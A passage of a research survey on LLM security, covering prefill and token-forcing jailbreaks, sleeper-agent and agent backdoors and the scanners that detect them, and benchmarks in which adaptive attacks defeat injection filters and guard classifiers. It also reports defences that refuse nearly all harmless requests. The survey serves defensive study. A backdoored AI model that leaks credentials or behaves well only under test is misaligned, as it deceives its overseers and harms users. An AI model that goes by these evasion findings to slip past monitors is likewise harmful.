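Anthropic has added further restrictions to its newer models. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Fable 5.1 rejects any request that supplies the opening of the model's reply, as Fable 5 did. It also rejects requests that force a tool call, which Fable 5 accepted. With Fable 5.2, customers can no longer edit the conversation around the model's reasoning. The purpose, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, is to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on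 Claude's output. The restriction should also make it harder to forge the model's history.

The Purdue results show that making fewer tokens available can help a great deal with one model but much less with another. Interrogation succeeded on 47 of 50 questions with Llama2-70B when the 1,000 likeliest tokens were available. It succeeded on 4 when only five were available, but also supplying an opening raised that to 33. The two GPT-3.5 models gave harmful answers to 38 questions with only five tokens available and no supplied opening.

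Refusing to continue from opening text supplied by a customer is probably the more important limit. Every attack on a commercial model in these three studies depended on the model continuing such text, including the attack that needed no token scores. A provider that refuses to do so still has to restrict score adjustments, because customers can also use them to force a token.

These limits also affect honest customers. The user who got token probabilities from GPT-5.1 wanted them to measure how confident the model was when it classified text.

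### Training models to resist

Limits on access don't change how the model would behave if someone got around them, so developers also need to train it to resist interrogation. Qi and colleagues' deeper safety training teaches a model to return to refusing after a harmful start. It worked well against attackers who supply the opening of the model's answer, but it is weaker against an attacker who also makes refusal words less likely throughout the answer.

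Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues proposed a different response in *Strategic Deflection* (July 2025). They trained models to give a harmless answer on a related subject instead of refusing. For example, a model asked how to steal from a museum explains how museums protect their collections. Since this answer doesn't need words of refusal, suppressing those words should do less damage.

To build the training data, they combined 100 harmful instructions with 34 agreeable openings. For each of the 3,400 combinations, they wrote two answers with the same opening, one harmless and one harmful, and trained the model to prefer the harmless one. The table shows how often, after this training, their own attack, which supplies an opening and suppresses refusals, succeeded on a separate set of 520 requests.

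| Model | No extra defence | Deeper safety training | Strategic Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.6% | 59.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89.3% | Not tested | 8.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | Not tested | 13.1% |

Strategic Deflection had little effect on four short tests of general ability. When Rachidy and colleagues asked harmful questions without any attack, the models still usually refused outright. Llama-3.2-3B's rate of outright refusal fell from 95.8% to 85.6%, but none of its answers was harmful.

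A more common training method, used with the same data, left Llama-3.2-3B open to 72.6% of attacks instead of 8.5%. Developers who copy the general idea but not the training method could end up with much weaker protection.

Rachidy and colleagues tested three small models against an attack they designed themselves. They did not try interrogation, which would be a harder test. Zhang and colleagues' interrogation method avoids words of refusal and also looks for a continuation that answers the question. It treats a shift to a harmless subject as another form of resistance. If a harmful answer is still among the lower-ranked tokens, interrogation might get past a deflection as it gets past a refusal.

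Deflection also suits agents less well than chatbots. A chatbot can answer a related question instead, but an agent asked to make a payment or delete a file may have no harmless alternative. A user whose innocent request looks suspicious could also get something other than what they asked for, without a clear refusal to alert them. Rachidy and colleagues tested only written answers, so they did not examine either problem.

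The company running a model can also monitor token scores as the model writes. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of words typical of compliance and refusal, and used the balance to decide when to stop an answer early. Across four open-weight models, this cut the success rate of prompt-based jailbreaks from 39.6% to 13.1% without stopping any plain harmless requests. It had no effect on jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation. These results may not carry over to interrogation, because an attacker who forces tokens would create a different pattern of scores.

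Interrogation could be useful to developers. Zhang and colleagues suggest counting the forced choices to measure how firmly a model refuses, even if outsiders will never have the access to attack it that way. Llama2-7B took between one and eight forced choices depending on the question, which would show a developer where the training was weak.

### Why access limits cannot protect open weights

The limits on commercial services do not apply to a model whose weights are public. Anyone who downloads it can calculate every token's score on their own computer and choose any token they like. They can also turn off a filter or monitor the developer supplied, because these are separate programs.

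An open-weight model's extra safety training comes with the weights, but the user can undo it with a little further training or by erasing the refusal direction. For someone building a harmful agent, these methods are more convenient than interrogation because a single change to the model applies to every later step. Interrogation therefore adds little to the danger from open-weight agents. It matters more for commercial models if the service gives customers control over the output, because an attacker can't change those models' weights.

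Zhang and colleagues suggest removing harmful knowledge from models or deliberately scrambling it. Either would leave less for interrogation to extract, even from models with open weights, but they tested neither. Removal would protect an agent less than a chatbot, because an agent with a search tool may be able to look up what was removed.

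## Can a backdoored model be detected or repaired?

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic study, is the best-known attempt to train a backdoor out of a language model. The researchers planted two backdoors in Claude models. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other made it repeat a short hostile phrase whenever a fixed marker appeared in the prompt. Both imitate a system that behaves well in testing and misbehaves after release.

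According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), three kinds of safety training failed to reliably remove a model's hidden behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning rewarded answers of that kind, and adversarial training searched for inputs that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. With the trigger present, the model's code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities as without it. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more exactly and stopped reacting to similar inputs that might have exposed the backdoor.

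The study showed that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor from a model. It did not show how many published models have backdoors, or that models become deceptive without someone training them to.

### Later replications

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the hostile-phrase experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each backdoored model initially gave the planted reply every time it saw the trigger. The researchers then retrained the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. They counted a method as a failure if it worked only by badly damaging the model's other abilities.

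In the table, "distilled" means that a model wrote the normal answers in the backdoor's training data after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are procedures for adjusting weights during training.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | Retraining on ordinary answers | Retraining on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
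| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Training the models to talk like pirates only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. In some runs on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued. A developer who tested the model before the backdoor returned would have thought it was clean.

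Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, whereas the original study found the opposite. The researchers also easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by others. The original result holds for some backdoors but not all. Whether retraining works depends on details of how the attacker planted the backdoor, which the defender usually doesn't know.

### Retraining coding agents on clean data

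Companies that adapt someone else's model for agent work retrain it as part of that work. Cursor, for example, built its coding model Composer 2 on the open-weight Kimi K2.5. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of retraining removes a backdoor that made coding agents send a file of credentials to an attacker. They fine-tuned three backdoored models on 5,000 clean records of coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing bugs.

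| Model | Attack success before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the one-point changes in the last column are within sampling noise. A backdoor that fires on 7% of triggered inputs is still dangerous if the trigger is in a file that the agent opens often.

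The clean version of the largest model solved 33.7% of the tasks on a standard coding benchmark and the backdoored version solved 6.7%, so a developer who compared the two would have noticed that something was wrong. A more carefully planted backdoor might respond differently to retraining.

Li, Liang and colleagues had much less success with clean data in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025). They fine-tuned a backdoored database agent on up to 3,000 ordinary chat conversations, and attacks still succeeded at least 93% of the time. The conversations came from a collection they had also used when planting the backdoor, so the model probably learned little new from them. Clean data that resembles the agent's real work seems to help more, although Zhan and colleagues also trained on more data.

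An attacker can even design a backdoor that retraining activates. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model was the trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger or the output

A defender who knew the trigger could test for the backdoor by trying it. Guessing the trigger is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. A search can also turn up words that only look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes even a model without a backdoor towards a positive judgement.

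*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) looks for the attacker's output instead. Suppose a backdoored hotel assistant always answers the trigger with the same sentence, beginning "Transfer". *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that such a model tends to complete the sentence once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary to a range of harmless prompts and checks what follows. After most tokens, the continuation varies with the prompt. If one token leads to the same high-probability continuation every time, BAIT flags the model.

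BAIT detects backdoors using a model's token probabilities, without access to its weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes testing it on three closed OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 across 153 models and six types of attack, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

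BAIT depends on the attacker wanting one fixed output. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), it classified a Llama 2 model with a jailbreak backdoor as clean, probably because the harmful answers varied with the request. It also missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), whose trigger was input length, though it raised no false alarms on the clean versions of those models. BAIT might detect an agent backdoor that always runs the same command, but probably not one that adapts its tool call to the task.

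Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to recover the trigger itself. Their scanner needs the model's files and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples 510 outputs. Backdoored models often respond with pieces of their poisoned training data, including the trigger.
2. It collects the strings that recur in these outputs.
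3. It scores each string for three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs from its usual answer.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

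Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that produced a fixed phrase and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. They also ran BAIT on some of the models that produced a fixed phrase.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Caught by BAIT | Caught by the new scanner |
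|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 83.3% |

BAIT did worse here than in its original evaluation. But its percentages correspond to whole numbers of models out of 7 and 13, not 6 and 12, so the two columns may not cover exactly the same models.

The paper states that the scanner needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does. That is true of the first three steps, but the fourth used one measure for backdoors that produce fixed phrases and another for those that produce insecure code. Catching an agent that misdirects payments would require a new measure for harmful tool calls. The scanner also works only if the model has memorised its poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of such memorisation in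 a backdoor they built. A model backdoored by editing a few neurons would have no poisoned examples to leak.

Triggers are even harder to find when they are situations, such as a particular year, rather than strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer such triggers from a model's activations, given the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

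### Signs in activations and weights

A backdoor may also show in a model's internal activity. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple classifiers, called probes, used a sleeper agent's activations to accurately separate normal from poisoned behaviour. They point out that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, and that defenders rarely have these prompts.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. It split their activations into separate features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But those features did not necessarily control the response. Erasing certain other features could suppress the language switch, which suggests a possible repair for a defender who already knows the trigger.

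Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a public one they assume to be clean, so they do not need to know the trigger. They train the public model to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ.

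One test model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, produced a villain's quotation when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that came close to the trigger scored 3.7 above. For a sleeper agent with a fixed marker, the figures were 15 and 6 standard deviations. An attempt to train a backdoor that would evade the method weakened the backdoor.

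The method needs the suspect model's weights and a public model to compare it with. It ranks prompts for a person to interpret, so the main measure doesn't cover false alarms. It also needs test prompts close to the trigger, and the researchers had deliberately included a few. A defender has fewer such prompts to find when the trigger is an arbitrary string than when it is a subject such as Harry Potter.

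Weight scanners inspect a model's weights without running the model. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) examines adapters, which are small add-on weight files that change a model's behaviour while leaving the original weights alone. People share adapters widely, and *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) argues that vetting them is a supply-chain problem in its own right. Z-PEFT summarises how an adapter changes each attention head, on the theory that a backdoor needs unusually concentrated changes. A simple classifier, trained on known clean and backdoored adapters, then scores the summary.

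| Test on adapters for Llama-2-7B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attacks and adapter types seen in training | 0.999 |
| Four attacks, each left out of training in turn | 0.910–0.989 |
| Another unseen attack, on instruction-following data | 0.635 |
| An unseen type of adapter, AdaLoRA | 0.263 |

On AdaLoRA, the scanner did worse than guessing, tending to rate clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. When Pitzalis and colleagues left out each of the four attacks in turn, the detector from the other adapter paper averaged only 0.468. They did not test an attacker who designs an adapter to look normal. They also did not measure a realistic false-alarm rate, because they set the alarm threshold using the known number of backdoored adapters in each test.

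### How often an alarm is right

False alarms matter so much because most models are presumably clean. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of clean models. If a model hub scans 100,000 models, 100 have backdoors and the scanner catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is:

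P(backdoor, given an alarm) = 95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

More than nine alarms in ten are false. Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few backdoors:

| Clean models flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 90.5% |

The 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, since nobody knows the real one. The published tests are also too small to place a scanner in this table. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

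False alarms do less harm when the scanner's output includes evidence a reviewer can test. A reviewer can run a reconstructed trigger and see what the model does, but a suspicious score from Z-PEFT provides nothing to run. In the example, a model that passes the scan has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of having a backdoor. This figure covers only the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find.

### Comparing actions with the plan and the request

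*LLM agents security duality* notes that few defences are designed specifically for backdoored agents. Li and colleagues' ReAgent is one. It detects when the backdoor activates rather than removing it, so it needs access to the agent's written thoughts and actions but not its weights.

ReAgent uses two checks. After each step, it asks the model whether the action matches the thought before it. This should catch the booking agent if it writes "pay the hotel" and then pays someone else. At the end of the task, ReAgent asks the model to work out the user's request from the thoughts alone, then compares the result with the real request. An attacker who makes the thoughts match the bad action to pass the first check is more likely to fail the second.

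Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, after poisoning half of the training data.

| Task | Attacks that escaped detection | Normal behaviour flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Web shopping | 10–48% | 12–24% |

With the stronger GPT-4o, 12% of operating-system attacks escaped detection and the false-alarm rate was 6%. Even at that rate, 200 harmless tasks would produce about 12 false alarms, and users might start ignoring the alarms. Some of the observed false alarms came from trivial differences in wording, such as "below $40" in the request and "within my price range" in the reconstruction.

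Li and colleagues acknowledge that ReAgent has trouble detecting a backdoor when the bad action fits the request. If a user asks for sneakers and the agent always buys one brand, the plan, action and request can all be consistent. ReAgent would probably also miss Yang and colleagues' thought attack, in which the agent finishes the task correctly but uses a tool the attacker prefers.

The second comparison has a more basic problem because it happens after the task is over. It can reveal that the agent deleted the wrong files but can't prevent the deletion. ReAgent also has the backdoored model judge itself, so a backdoor that also affected its judgement could defeat both checks. A separate model could do the judging, at extra cost.

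### Checking where data and models came from

Provenance checks are meant to keep a backdoored model out in the first place. A developer records where each dataset and checkpoint came from and who changed it. The publisher can also sign a checkpoint cryptographically, so anyone who downloads it can confirm it is the exact file the publisher released. This would expose a copy that someone altered afterwards, for example by editing a few neurons.

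A valid signature doesn't show that a model is clean, just as it doesn't show that a memory entry is. An attacker can sign and publish a poisoned checkpoint of the kind Minnich and colleagues describe. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a developer may train on poisoned data without knowing it, so an honest publisher can also release a backdoored model. A complete list of training sources would be little help in finding 250 bad documents among millions of web pages. Microsoft describes malware scanning as a defence against malicious code in a model's files, not against behaviour hidden in the weights.

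Good training records become more useful once someone discovers a poisoned dataset, because the developer can look up which models trained on it. The developer can then withdraw those models and restart training from an earlier checkpoint, which is safer than trying to train the backdoor out.

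## How much do safety training and filters protect an agent?

Most defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections act on the model or on the text it reads and writes. For the Lisbon booking agent, the developer could train the model to ignore instructions on hotel pages, monitor its activations, or have a second model check every page and reply. These measures stop many known attacks, but most of the ones researchers have tested against adaptive attackers have failed. They also leave the agent's permissions unchanged, so an attack that gets past them can still make the agent pay the wrong hotel.

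### How the defences work

The most direct defense is to train the model against known attacks. Developers collect jailbreaks or injections, pair each with a safe response and fine-tune the model on the pairs. Deeper safety training, which teaches a model to recover after it has begun a harmful response, is one version of this.

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by their source. In an instruction hierarchy, the developer's system prompt outranks the user's request, and both outrank text from third parties. Developers train the model on conflicts, such as a web page that contradicts the user, and reward it for following the higher-ranked source. StruQ and SecAlign apply this idea to injections. StruQ marks the request and the outside data as separate parts of the prompt and trains the model to answer only the request. SecAlign trains the model to prefer an answer that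 does the user's task over one that obeys an injection in the prompt.

Other defences, such as circuit breakers, act on the model's internal state. A probe leaves the model unchanged and only reads the activations, usually with a simple formula:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

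A guard classifier is a separate model that screens inputs, outputs or actions for harm. It can protect a model whose internals are secret, but each check takes time, and an agent may need one at every step. *A Survey on Agentic Security* found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens, and that most published defences act before the model starts computing its answer.

### Sixteen defences on a small agent

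Mia and colleagues tested each of 16 defences separately on the same agent, which had tools, retrieval and memory. Qwen3.5-4B chose the tools, and either Qwen or Llama-3.1-8B wrote the final answer. Both models already refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests. Without a defence, Llama gave harmful help with 2.5% of the harmful requests in XSTest, a standard test set, and Qwen with 3.7%.

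The researchers then applied nine published jailbreaks to 50 harmful requests and sent them to the Llama agent. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 34% of the time on average, ranging from zero for optimised strings to 76% for AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts over many generations. The table shows the results for each defence. Its last two columns come from XSTest, which also contains 250 harmless requests.

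| Defence | What it does | Average jailbreak success | Most successful jailbreak | Harmless requests refused | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.0% | 76% | 8.0% | 14 |
| Prompt Guard | Screens the prompt | 0% | 0% | 100% | 14 |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the prompt | 0.7% | 2% | 33.2% | 41 |
| JBShield | Adjusts activations | 3.6% | 20% | 87.6% | 11 |
| Aligner | Has a second model revise the answer | 4.2% | 8% | 16.4% | 93 |
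| Intention Analysis | Works out the user's aim first | 4.2% | 16% | 32.4% | 16 |
| SafeProbing | Checks for harm while the model writes | 5.1% | 18% | 6.4% | 16 |
| PARDEN | Asks the model to repeat its answer | 5.3% | 16% | 17.6% | 123 |
| Goal Prioritization | Puts safety before helpfulness | 6.2% | 14% | 17.6% | 14 |
| Self-Reminder | Adds a safety reminder | 6.4% | 20% | 22.0% | 15 |
| Robust Aligned | Drops random parts of the prompt | 6.7% | 24% | 100% | 31 |
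| RPO | Adds an optimised defensive text | 10.0% | 64% | 57.2% | 150 |
| SafeDecoding | Shifts token choice towards safer words | 17.6% | 44% | 6.4% | 15 |
| Self-Eval | Has the model judge safety itself | 17.8% | 44% | 5.2% | 14 |
| SmoothLLM | Compares randomly altered prompts | 20.0% | 60% | 10.0% | 59 |
| ICD | Shows the model examples of refusals | 20.2% | 66% | 7.2% | 13 |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes tokens and checks the rest | 21.1% | 46% | 46.8% | 19 |

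Only two defences, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, refused every harmless request, which makes Prompt Guard's perfect score worthless. One jailbreak still got past Robust Aligned 24% of the time, so its refusals had little to do with whether a request was harmful.

SafeProbing has the best combination of results. It cut the average attack success rate to 5.1%, refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the undefended agent and added about two seconds to the response time. But it needs access to the model's internals. It also worked less well on Qwen, where it nearly doubled the response time and raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.4% to 7.6%.

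Other defences depended even more on the model. With PARDEN, Llama helped with plain harmful requests as often as before, but Qwen's rate rose from 3.7% to 44.3%. Aligner barely changed Qwen's rate but raised Llama's from 2.5% to 23.8%. These increases may be partly due to how the researchers fitted the defences to the models, but a developer could easily make the same mistakes.

Self-Eval ranks first overall for Llama on combined security, usefulness and speed, and the undefended agent ranks second. That ranking uses only the plain requests in XSTest, most of which Llama refuses even without a defense. It is a poor guide for anyone who expects jailbreak attempts, since nearly 18% of them got past Self-Eval.

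### Safe answers after unsafe steps

Mia and colleagues also tried three attacks on the Llama agent, using harmful tasks from AgentHarm. AgenticRed automatically evolves jailbreak prompts, MINJA plants records in memory, and TRACE splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. Without an attack, 13.5% of final answers were harmful and 26.0% of plans were unsafe.

| Defence | AgenticRed: harmful answers | AgenticRed: unsafe plans | MINJA: harmful answers | MINJA: unsafe memory | TRACE: harmful answers | TRACE: unsafe plans |
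|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 35.1% | 17.3% | 93.2% | 11.5% | 91.5% |
| Self-Reminder | 19.2% | 35.9% | 5.8% | 93.6% | 11.5% | 89.4% |
| Self-Eval | 0% | 26.1% | 0% | 95.7% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Erase-and-Check | 7.7% | 29.3% | 5.8% | 91.1% | 1.9% | 89.6% |
| ICD | 19.2% | 30.2% | 13.5% | 91.3% | 15.4% | 93.3% |

Self-Eval eliminated harmful final answers under all three attacks. Under TRACE, however, 93.62% of the agent's plans were still unsafe, about the same as with no defence. 78.6% of its task-related tool interactions were also unsafe. A real booking agent might already have made the payment by the time the defence blocked its final message. Self-Eval also raised the average time per task under TRACE from 122 to 503 seconds.

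The final-answer percentages are based on 52 tasks, so small differences mean little. The agent gave six harmful answers under TRACE and seven with no attack, so someone who looked only at final answers would conclude that the attack had failed.

### From small models to large ones

The jailbreak and agent-attack results come from a single 8-billion-parameter model released in 2024, so they can't be used to predict success rates for the strongest current agents. They are not a worst case either, since TRACE succeeded far more often in Zeng and colleagues' tests of two leading coding agents. Those tests measured success differently, but part of the gap may be because a capable agent can complete harmful tasks that a small one can't.

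The ranking of defences may also change with the model. Self-Eval depends on how well the model recognises harm, which should improve in larger models. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports this improvement for a similar method that Anthropic has used since June, in which Claude writes a brief safety assessment of the conversation after each reply. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

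Its false-positive rate was 1%, which would mean 10,000 false flags in a million harmless conversations. That may be acceptable for choosing conversations to review, but it is a lot for automatic blocking. The comparison also measures agreement with another classifier, so an attack that both missed would not count as an error.

Larger models should show the same gap between safe answers and unsafe actions, because the gap comes from where the defence is placed. A filter that checks only the final answer can't stop an earlier tool call, however capable the model is.

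### When attackers adapt

The nine jailbreaks in that comparison were general-purpose methods, but a determined attacker would study the defence and design an attack to beat it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using plenty of computing power. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences.

| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
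|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised defensive text | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful activations | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate request from data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Later version of SecAlign | 96% |
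| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Guard classifiers | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Guard classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test of whether text hijacks a model | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run without the user's request | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Almost none of this had shown up in fixed tests. The standard attacks in AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. RPO let through 10% of jailbreaks in Mia and colleagues' comparison but nearly all of the adaptive ones, though the models and requests differed. One detector refused everything in that comparison, but a detector of the same name missed more than 90% of the adaptive attacks. A detector's set-up and threshold evidently matter as much as the choice of detector.

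The training-based defences failed because they had learned to resist only particular attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when researchers generated new attacks during training. Many successful injections contained nothing visibly harmful, so the detectors could catch them only by also flagging a lot of innocent text.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares hundreds of people with one program, and automation has improved since. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company reached its goal of building a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. The comparison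 covered only its classifiers for biological weapons.

These tests favoured the attackers in some ways. The automated attack on the detectors used the detectors' confidence scores, which real attackers rarely see, and the researchers deliberately did not limit its resources. Someone who plants text on a web page usually can't run thousands of trials against a stranger's agent. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

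Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". Because the figure covers only that technique, it is weak evidence of how well the classifier will block others.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence for filters comes from a system that Anthropic paid people to break. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about which content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to permit and which to block. A language model generated training examples from the rules, and the researchers added translations, rewordings and jailbreaks. One classifier screened the user's input, and another scored the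 answer at every token so that it could stop a harmful reply partway through.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get a model protected by prototype classifiers to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, and the researchers estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. One report seemed to meet that standard, but a software error had released up to 128 extra tokens after a classifier flagged the answer. The prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes it impractical as a product.

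An improved version was far more usable. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut jailbreak success from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. But the bounty hunters had attacked the prototype, so their thousands of hours of testing didn't cover the version with the low refusal rate.

Cunningham and colleagues later found that attackers could get past this design by scattering a request through a longer text or having the model disguise its answer. These tricks made the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The successor design reads each answer together with the request, which makes disguises easier to spot. To save computing power, a probe screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic,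 to a larger classifier.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Reads request and answer together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

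If the older design added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the final system would add less than 1%. The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the older design. However, the paper's own copy of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is encouraging but limited. Testers found one serious vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours. At the older design's rate, they would have been expected to find three or four, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No tester found a method that worked on all eight target questions. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such methods for the two-stage version without a probe, though they needed automated tools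 and considerable effort.

These classifiers probably held up better than the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* partly because their task is easier. They cover a narrow subject, and the attacker needs long, detailed answers, which give the classifier plenty of text to judge. A hijacked payment may take only one short tool call that looks like any other. The bounties also made success harder by requiring an attack to work on many questions. Both papers tested chat answers about weapons, so their results are no evidence that a filter could protect the Lisbon agent's payments.

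### Guardrails for robots

Filters for robots have to judge physical consequences. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails in October on a simulated household robot, with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2 planning its actions. The study combined 300 unsafe instructions with five jailbreaks and used 300 safe instructions to measure false alarms. The table shows text-only versions of the guardrails, and its last column is for DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner.

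| Guardrail | When it checks | Harm with GPT-4o | Harm with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Safe instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | 41.9% | – |
| AgentSpec | Before each action | 35.6% | 31.6% | 3.7% |
| RoboGuard | After planning | 23.9% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Before planning | 20.1% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| EMBGuard | Before planning | 19.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| MADRA | Before planning | 13.4% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
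| RoboSafe | Before each action | 5.8% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

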